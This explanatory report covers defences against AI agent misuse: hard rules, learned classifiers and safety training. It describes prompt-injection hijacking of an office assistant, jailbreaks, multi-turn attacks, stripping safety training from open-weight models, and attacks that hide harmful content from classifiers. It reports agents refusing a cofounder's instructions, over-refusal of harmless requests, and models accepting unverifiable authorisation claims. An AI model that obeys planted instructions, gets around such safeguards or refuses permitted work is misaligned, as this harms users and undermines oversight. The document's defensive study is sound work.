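# Stopping the misuse of AI agents: hard rules, learned classifiers and safety training against attackers who adapt

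## What is agent misuse, and what can be done to stop it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Agent misuse means deliberately using an agent to cause harm. The attacker may be the person who gives the agent its task, or an outsider who targets an honest user's agent by planting instructions in a web page, file or message that it reads. To defend against both, developers train the model to refuse, run separately trained classifiers that judge its text or actions, and write hard rules, which are checks in ordinary code that flag or block an action whatever the model produces. Each defence acts at a different point in the agent's work, and its strengths depend a good deal on that point.

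### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the environment in which everything runs, and a harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model. Engineers also use "harness" for the program that connects the model to the other parts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this program in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is the name of a tool plus the arguments to pass to it. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. This loop can run for hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model writes a message to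 the user instead.

Picture an office assistant built this way. It can read an inbox, query a customer database and send email. Its user asks for a summary of this week's supplier emails, to be sent to a colleague. A normal run goes like this:

1. The harness builds the prompt from the standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the user's request.
2. The model proposes a call to the inbox tool, with the suppliers and the dates as arguments.
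3. The harness runs the call and appends the emails to the prompt.
4. The model, with the request and the emails now in one text, proposes a call to the sending tool, with the colleague's address and a summary as arguments.
5. The harness sends the email and appends a confirmation, and the model tells the user that the job is done.

The customer database plays no part here. The assistant has access to it because other jobs need it.

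A chatbot given the same emails would have returned a paragraph, which the user would have read, perhaps fixed, and sent. A chat answer does harm only if a person acts on it, whereas a tool call takes effect when the harness runs it, and a sent email is hard to get back. *PlanGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents, covers only attacks that trigger tool calls, because deleted files and transferred funds carry a much higher risk of irreversible damage than bad text does. How much damage is possible depends on what someone has allowed the agent to do, so an assistant with no access to the customer database cannot leak it.

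Attackers also exploit the way the loop mixes commands with data. A conventional program can receive the two through separate channels. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent puts everything in a single context, with only textual separators between the parts, and the model processes it as one continuous sequence. A sentence in a supplier's email can therefore affect the model much as a sentence from the user would.

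### Two attacks on the same assistant

In case A, one of the supplier emails contains instructions, planted without the user's knowledge, to send the customer list to an address outside the company. If the attack works, the model proposes a database query that nobody in the office asked for, then an email to that address, and may well finish the summary too. This is hijacking, which the research literature mostly calls indirect prompt injection. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST classes it as the latest form of a very old security problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The attacker does not control the user's request or the standing instructions, and relies on the agent fetching the planted text during its normal work.

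In case B, the user is a fraudster who wants the agent to write and send deceptive emails, and nobody has tampered with the inbox. This is user misuse, and real attackers have already misused coding agents in this way. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for user misuse, because earlier agent benchmarks had mostly assumed a harmless user and a malicious third party.

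The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) distinguishes misuse from hijacking by whether the attacker is the end user or whoever supplies the outside content. This distinction determines what a defender can rely on. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes hijacking as involving a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source with no authority to direct the agent. The defender can therefore use the user's request as a trusted standard. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) calls it the only trusted statement of intent in the system. In case A, the request mentions supplier emails and a colleague, but it gives no reason to open the customer database and does not include the stranger's address. A defender only needs to notice that the proposed action does not follow from the request, without working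 out which emails are harmful or finding the planted text. Wang and colleagues found some version of this check at the core of the published defences against prompt injection.

Case B passes the same check because the user requests deceptive emails and the tool calls deliver them. Anthropic explains in *How we contain Claude across products* that its own safeguards are anchored to the user's intent, so a classifier has nothing anomalous to catch when the user types the instruction. Judging case B requires another standard, such as the provider's usage policy, the law, or a judgement about how the emails will affect their recipients, and all of these need interpretation. The actions themselves may reveal little. In AgentHarm, each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. Both tasks in one pair involve a search and an email, but in the harmful version the agent looks for a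 seller of forged passports and emails an order, while in the harmless version it looks up a consulate and emails a report of a lost passport.

The trusted standard in hijacking also has gaps. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment for hijacking, includes a task in which the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a chat workspace and says that her email address is on her website. The request specifies the action, but the agent has to get the address from the website, so whoever controls the website controls an argument of the tool call. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent. In a borderline case, an outsider persuades a well-meaning employee to paste a ready-made prompt into the agent. The attacker's words then arrive as the user's request, which looks like case B to the defender.

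Agents can also do harm that nobody asked for, by misreading a vague instruction or taking a shortcut the user wouldn't want. Anthropic treats this risk as separate from both kinds of misuse, although some of the same defences limit it.

### Where the three defences act

Safety training adjusts the model's internal parameters using many examples of attacks, each paired with the response its developers want. If the training has worked, the model in case A treats the planted instructions as just another part of the mail, and in case B it declines to write the emails. Safety training adds no separate check while the agent is working. It makes the desired responses more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and the model can still fail on an input unlike those in the training.

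Learned classifiers run alongside the main model. A classifier is usually a smaller model that scores some piece of the loop's traffic, and the system blocks that piece or sends it for review if the score is above a chosen threshold. It can check the user's request, a tool result before it enters the prompt, the main model's answer or a proposed tool call. In case A, the obvious place to check is the incoming mail, for text that reads like an instruction to the assistant. In case B, it is the fraudster's request and the drafted emails. One variant, the probe, scores the main model's internal activity instead of text, for example how far the model's attention has shifted from the user's instructions to a passage in an email.

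Hard rules act between the model and its tools. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes a "policy engine" that intercepts each proposed call before it runs, compares it with predefined rules, and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm. For example, the engine could block any purchase over $500 and ask for confirmation between $100 and $500. Security engineers have long called this general design a reference monitor, a small trusted program that checks every action and that the agent cannot alter. If the office assistant may send mail only to the company's own addresses, the theft in case A fails at the last step even when the planted instructions fully control the model.

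The same rule would stop the fraudster in case B from writing to customers, but only by stopping everyone from doing so, and a sales office could not work that way. A rule cannot detect the intent behind an email. Asking the user to confirm is a sensible precaution in case A, but it is useless in case B because the user is the fraudster.

Whether hard rules can stop user misuse also depends on who controls them, since they mostly protect whoever installs them. In Codex, according to Bolin, the software on the user's side determines the tools and much of the instructions, while OpenAI's server controls the system message, the highest-priority part of the prompt. An employee who misuses the office assistant is still bound by any limits the employer has set, but a fraudster who runs an agent on a private computer can choose its tools and leave out the limits. That leaves the provider's defences,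 mainly the model's training and any classifiers on its servers.

Wang and colleagues group defences differently, by whether they work on text, on the model or on the execution of actions. Their execution level includes systems that use a second language model to check whether a tool call fits the user's task. Such a system checks tool calls at the same point as a hard rule would, but a trained model makes the decision, so it belongs with the learned classifiers when considering what an attacker can fool.

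### Alarms and boundaries

Hard rules are either detection rules or hard boundaries. A detection rule raises an alarm when a fixed pattern or threshold is met, such as more than fifty emails in an hour, or a query to the customer database followed by an email to an outside address. A hard boundary makes an action impossible. Examples include the list of permitted recipients, a database account without permission to export records, and a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment where the agent's code runs without access to the wider network.

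*AgentShield* (2026) combines both forms. It plants decoy tools that no legitimate task needs and decoy credentials that never appear in legitimate traffic, so any use of them is a sign that the agent has been hijacked. It also checks the arguments of real tools against a list of allowed values.

An alarm only stops misuse if someone responds, and by then the customer list may be gone. A boundary needs no response. In Anthropic's example, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the attempt comes from a user, an attacker or the model itself. However, an alarm can cover behaviour that would be impractical to forbid. For example, an office can investigate when its assistant sends fifty emails in an hour. If it blocked them instead, the assistant couldn't email customers on the day prices change.

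Some boundaries depend on what the agent has already read. Taint tracking marks data from untrusted sources and restricts what the agent may do with it. A simple version in Díaz and colleagues' paper bars the agent from sending external email just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. A stricter version would be awkward for the office assistant, because every supplier email comes from outside and would be marked, but the user wants a summary of those emails sent.

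### How to measure a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of campaigns of attempts, in which the attacker gets what was sought. The two units can give very different numbers. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, a campaign of $n$ attempts succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts are seldom independent. An attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than this, and one who resends an email that the model reliably ignores will succeed less often. NIST still recommends testing repeated attempts, because a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs.

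Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Aljumaily and colleagues count only attacks that cause an unauthorised effect, so an attack fails if a monitor blocks the call, even if the planted text fooled the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its training or its guards. In tests of user misuse, Andriushchenko and colleagues score how much of the harmful task the agent completes, because a jailbreak may leave the agent too incoherent to help a criminal.

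The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that a defence flags or blocks. It also depends on the unit. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of tool calls and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of tasks that take 20 calls. A low attack success rate means little without this figure or a similar one, because a defence that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore also report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.

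A static test replays attacks chosen before the defence was known. It takes little effort to run and is easy to repeat, but Debenedetti and colleagues consider it inadequate on its own, because it is very easy to build a fragile defence that stops any particular attack. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack until it works. This is more realistic. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes real adversaries as constantly seeking new attacks and tailoring them to particular targets and defences.

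Adaptive tests differ in how much access and knowledge they give the attacker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates attackers who have the model's parameters from those who can only query it and read the replies. It also separates attackers who know the exact task, down to file names and recipients, from those who have to plant text that works whatever the user asks. The sender of the email in case A would usually be in the weaker position on both counts, without the model's parameters or any way of knowing what the user will ask when the assistant next opens the inbox.

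## How far can safety training stop an agent from being misused?

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, teaches it to continue almost any kind of text, including scam emails. Safety training comes later and changes which continuations the model is likely to produce. Developers have used separate methods to train models to refuse users' harmful requests and to ignore planted instructions, and the results have differed.

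### Training a model to refuse

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described what became the standard method in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them. People then compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

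$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For example, an answer that scores two points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the raters reliably prefer a polite refusal to a well-written scam email, the model learns to refuse requests for scam emails.

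Anthropic replaced much of the human labour with AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave a model a short list of written principles. The model used a principle to criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model, instead of a person, then judged which of two answers was less harmful, and the researchers used those judgements to train the reward model.

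OpenAI later taught models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about that text before answering (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, *Deliberative Alignment*, 2024). *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) based training on how harmful the output is, rather than on the user's presumed intent. A model trained this way might outline how a scam works but decline to write the emails.

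### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. Testers or an automated search find inputs that defeat the current model, then developers pair each input with the response they wanted and retrain the model. The process then repeats with the retrained model.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) automated this loop in *HarmBench*, using a program that kept updating a pool of attacks while the model trained against them. The model resisted attacks found by that kind of search much better than the other models they compared, but its advantage was smaller against attacks that worked differently. In December 2025 OpenAI described a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser, where a model trained to find prompt injections supplies new attacks for the agent to train against. OpenAI also conceded that month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according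 to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Ranking instructions by their source

To resist hijacking, a model has to learn whose instructions take priority. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues ranked the developer's system message above the user's messages, and both above tool results (*The Instruction Hierarchy*, 2024). To teach the model what to do when instructions at different levels were compatible, they split ordinary requests into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to carry out the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranked one. In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, resistance to jailbreaks also rose by more than 30%, although the researchers had left jailbreaks out of the training data.

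The ranking only works if the model can tell where each piece of text came from. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) puts the request and the outside data in separate fields, divided by reserved markers, and a small program strips any copy of those markers from the data so that an attacker cannot forge a boundary. The researchers then trained the model on examples that had instructions planted in the data field, and the target output always answered the genuine request. Simple hand-written injections almost never worked afterwards. An automated search that used the model's own parameters still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

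*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) also shows the model the answer it should avoid. Each example has an input $x$ containing an injection, a good response $y_w$ that does the user's task and a bad response $y_l$ that obeys the injection. With $\pi$ for the model in training, $\pi_0$ for the same model before training and $\beta$ for a constant that sets how strongly the two may differ, training minimises

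$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Attack success rates dropped below 10% for every type of injection the researchers tried, including types much more sophisticated than those in the training data. However, attackers who tailored their methods to StruQ and SecAlign later broke both defenses.

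This is the right lesson for case A, where a supplier's email tells the office assistant to send out the customer list. It gives little protection in case B, where the fraudster asks for deceptive emails, unless the system message forbids them. The ranking also fits some legitimate tasks poorly. For example, a user may ask an agent to work through the to-do list in a shared file, which requires the agent to follow the instructions in that file.

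### Two early accounts of why refusals fail

In *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave an influential explanation based on two problems. The first, competing objectives, arises because a model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harm, so an attacker can write a request that the model cannot refuse without violating one of its other goals. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand a harmful request in an unusual form without recognising that it should refuse. They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing, and for each request at least one of their attack methods worked on each model. They doubted that larger models would solve this, because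 the conflict comes from the training goals and a larger model understands a wider range of unusual forms.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that most of the difference lay in the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer. A model without safety training became nearly as safe as a trained one when the researchers started its answer with the opening words of a refusal. When they started a safety-trained Llama 2 model's answer with a few words of compliance, it went on to give harmful answers more than 40% of the time.

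Both accounts describe earlier models, and later training has addressed parts of each. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which cut the same attack's success rate to below 5%. Deliberative alignment addresses the mismatch, because a model that works out what a disguised request means can apply the policy to it. Reasoning also gives the model a chance to refuse after a bad start. But neither change removes the conflict between goals, which is stronger in agents than in chatbots because developers train agents hard to finish tasks.

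### Refusals in agents

The first tests of agents showed that refusals learned in chat carried over poorly to agent tasks. AgentHarm, the benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues, has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories of harm, from fraud to harassment, and uses simulated tools to avoid real harm. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o earned 48.4% of the available points for harmful work, and Mistral Large 2 earned 82.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned only 13.5% and refused 85% of the tasks. A single all-purpose jailbreak text, adapted from one for chatbots, raised the harm score to 72.7% for GPT-4o and 68.7% for Claude, removing most of Claude's advantage. The high scores also mean that the jailbroken models were still competent enough to carry out the work.

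Kumar, Lau and colleagues found the same weakness in browser agents in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (2024). They wrote 100 harmful browser tasks, and agents attempted many that the same models refused as chatbots. When people reworded the requests, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100, and one based on OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview attempted 63. Counting attempts is a looser standard than AgentHarm's, which scores completed work. Agents may refuse less because they often begin a turn with a tool call, which has no natural place for the usual opening words of a refusal.

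Those models are now several generations old. HackerNoon reported that, with no protection beyond the model itself, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about 88% of malicious computer-use tasks, Sonnet 4.5 refused 86% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused 78%. The larger models still failed to refuse roughly one malicious task in eight.

Newer models have a mixed record on refusals. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its coding agent much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that they refuse malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as other recent Claude models. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than the earlier Claude Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims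 of authorisation that it cannot verify.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results for the model without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. Of the models compared, it helped with harmless and dual-use security work at the highest rate and refused malicious requests at the lowest. Dual-use work, such as finding software flaws, helps both defenders and attackers. The two results are related because a model that rarely refuses to help a security researcher will also help more people who falsely claim to be one.

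Resistance to hijacking has improved much more clearly, though it depends heavily on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed without added safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. The much slower rise suggests that some attacks almost always failed while others succeeded quickly.

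Claude Opus 5 did much better. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios and that, on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts fell to 2.0%, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is for Anthropic's own software, so safeguards outside the model may have contributed. Mythos 5.1 then became Anthropic's most robust model on an external hijacking benchmark, and Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every hijacking test that Anthropic reported. However, Anthropic warns in its summary that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, also reported progress for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

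This difference between misuse and hijacking makes sense because honest users almost never want an agent to obey instructions planted by a stranger, so training the agent to ignore them sacrifices little. Refusing more user requests, however, turns away some people with good reasons, so a developer may accept a lower refusal rate and catch the remaining misuse another way.

### Attackers who keep talking

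Many safety tests send a model one harmful message and score the reply. A real user who is refused can rephrase the request, invent a role for the model or approach the goal in small steps. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates tests of fixed jailbreaks from tests of jailbreaks over several turns. A large comparison from the network company Cisco shows how much the results can differ.

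Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt between turns, with strategies such as role play, rewording after a refusal and gradual escalation. That test included 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, about 466 attacks per model. Success rates per attack ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% over several turns.

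| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

More turns don't always help the attacker. Amazon's three Nova models all resisted attacks better over several turns than in a single turn, and Nova 2 Lite went from a poor single-turn result to the best multi-turn result of the 15 models. These results contradict SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), which says that success rates climb for every model. The single-turn and multi-turn tests also used different sets of attacks, sorted into different categories, so the gap between the two ranges doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the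 extra turns.

Other features of the design also limit how far the figures apply to agents. Cisco tested bare models, without a finished product's system prompts and filters. It chose its prompts partly because they were hard to resist, so the rates don't estimate how often misuse succeeds in practice. The models' weakest areas on single prompts included hate speech and profanity, and Conley and Chang acknowledge that their set may underrepresent long tasks and tasks that use tools. Small differences between models also mean little. With about 466 attacks each, a rate near 11% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, and more if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. That is most of the five-point gap between the lowest and highest rates for Claude models, 11.2% and 16.2%.

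These objections don't account for the large differences. Switching on reasoning halved the attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast in the same test, which fits the idea that a model that can reason can refuse late as well as early. The success rate was not close to zero against any model. Conley and Chang conclude that protection has to move outside the model. Cisco sells that kind of protection, as SiliconANGLE notes, but the 11% multi-turn success rate against one of the best-defended models still supports the conclusion.

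### Models that anyone can retrain

All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. Some developers publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Anyone who has them can train the model further to remove its refusals. This takes far less effort than building a capable model, because safety training mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. The shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found are consistent with this, since changing the first few words of an answer takes little effort.

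In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics processor and less than $200 to retrain Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model. Its refusal rate fell to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests, while its general abilities stayed about the same. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed that refusals can be removed without retraining. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), they examined 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found that each had a single pattern of internal activity that largely controlled whether it refused. Suppressing the pattern stopped most refusals and had little effect on the models' other abilities.

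Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues simulated retraining attacks during training and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues soon found that modest changes to the attack could defeat them (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of a model's pretraining data, and the model resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such text. But filtering works for specialised knowledge, not for general abilities such as writing a persuasive email or searching a database. The fraudster in case B needs those abilities, and developers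 can't remove them because offices want them in an assistant too.

Users of an open-weight model can remove its safety training, so training against user misuse stops only those who leave it in place. Training against hijacking remains more useful. A company that runs a downloaded model as its office assistant wants the model to ignore planted instructions, so it has no reason to remove that training. An attacker can download the same model and practice attacks on it, but cannot change the copy that reads the company's mail.

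### What training is worth, and what it may cost

Where the provider does keep control of the model, safety training has advantages that are hard to get from a separate check. The developer pays for it once, and it adds no cost or delay to each request. It applies wherever the model is used, including from a fraudster's own computer through the provider's service. The model also has the whole conversation and every tool result in its prompt when it chooses an action, whereas a hard rule may check only a single tool call. The model can therefore refuse to send an email that such a rule would allow but that completes a fraud planned twenty steps earlier.

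Cisco's figures also support the claim that training stops casual misuse, where someone asks once and gives up. Fewer than 4% of single-prompt attacks succeeded against each Claude model, even though Cisco had selected difficult prompts. But even with the full context of a conversation, a model can't check facts outside it, such as whether a user who claims permission to test a company's network really has it. Anthropic deals with part of this problem by controlling access. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, available as Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and as Mythos to organisations that apply for access.

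The best-documented side effect of refusal training is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *XSTest* with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. The results for Sonnet 5 suggest that developers still face some version of the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, although Anthropic's more recent models rarely refuse harmless requests in ordinary chat.

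*Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that”* (simeon_c, November 2026) argues that strong refusal training can itself cause misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that works against the user's or developer's aims. The essay followed an incident in which AI agents had refused a cofounder's instructions. According to simeon_c, developers now train models to resist manipulation more persistent and sophisticated than any human has to withstand, and a mind made that resistant would become paranoid about anything near the forbidden subject. The essay therefore proposes removing most cybersecurity safeguards, both the trained refusals and the filters that shut an agent down. For biological weapons, simeon_c would keep the classifiers but drop the refusal training. While accepting that unskilled attackers would gain from this, simeon_c expects defenders to gain too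 and argues that skilled attackers already get around the safeguards.

The essay offers one incident and some predictions, with no experimental data. Its general mechanism is plausible. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training can have broad effects. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, it gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. But that model was trained to do harm, and training a model to refuse harm may not spread in the same way. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 don't show a simple trade-off either. It cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and scored slightly worse for misaligned behaviour overall, but it ignored explicit constraints less often. The two models differ in many ways, so this is weak evidence for or against the essay's argument.

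The main experiment simeon_c proposes would settle more. Testers would give a model tasks that move gradually closer to cybersecurity and measure whether its misbehaviour towards the user increases. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so repeating the experiment on both could show the effect of the filters. To isolate the effect of refusal training, testers would need a version of the model without it. Anthropic already makes such "helpful-only" versions for its own safety tests, so it could run the comparison now.

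## How do learned misuse classifiers work?

A learned classifier adds a separate check for misuse, which developers can retrain or adjust the threshold of without changing the main model. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the first version in January 2025 and, a year later, one that needs much less compute.

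### From written rules to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed categories, the classifier refuses too many harmless questions about the subject.

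The researchers then use the rules to produce training data. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Language models translate and paraphrase these examples and apply known jailbreak techniques to them, and another automated process generates new attacks. The researchers also add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors. When a new danger appears, they can add a rule and generate new examples.

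They use this data to train two classifiers, both of them language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer while the main model is producing it, and after each token it estimates

$$P(y=1 \mid t_1,\dots,t_k),$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are the tokens so far and $y=1$ means that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer at that token. Users can therefore still watch an answer appear word by word, with no wait for a check at the end.

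A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers. For the more practical of their two systems, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, the false alarm rate could be at most half a percentage point above the unguarded model's.

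### What the first version achieved

The main test looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that work on most of the forbidden questions in a subject. These worry Anthropic most because a novice trying to make a weapon needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and cannot tell when one is wrong. The company invited 405 red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at over 3,000 hours, with a central estimate of 4,720.

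Each answer was scored against a checklist of key facts drawn from an unguarded model's answers to the same question. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's average score. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. The most successful attackers mostly exploited the scoring, by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers that happened to cover checklist items.

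The prototype that withstood this test also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable in a product. The figures usually quoted for the added refusals and computing of Constitutional Classifiers come from a later system, built on a smaller model and limited to chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7% more computing. Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automatically generated attacks. Anthropic reports that the success rate per attack fell from 86% to 4.4%. It also acknowledges that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

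A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. During the 2025 test, a software error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the fault. A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

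### Judging the question and answer together

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, and attackers learned to hide the harm in the connection between them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model put them together. In output obfuscation, the model answers in an agreed code, such as innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so the answer looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt.

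Disguises of this kind lower the quality of the answers an attacker gets. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that a better disguise might barely reduce accuracy.

The developers' remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It took 50% more computing to run than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they added a smaller classifier that reads every exchange first and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing, so the developers can set that stage to flag exchanges very readily. About 10% of the traffic reached the second stage, and with other engineering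 improvements the computing needed fell by a factor of 5.4.

### Linear probes

The final design replaced the small classifier with something cheaper still. While a language model reads and writes, it computes thousands of numbers for each token, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe reuses them. With $h_t$ for the list of activations at token $t$, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

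$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b).$$

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in $w$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and turns the total into a probability using $\sigma$, the same function the reward model uses in safety training. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

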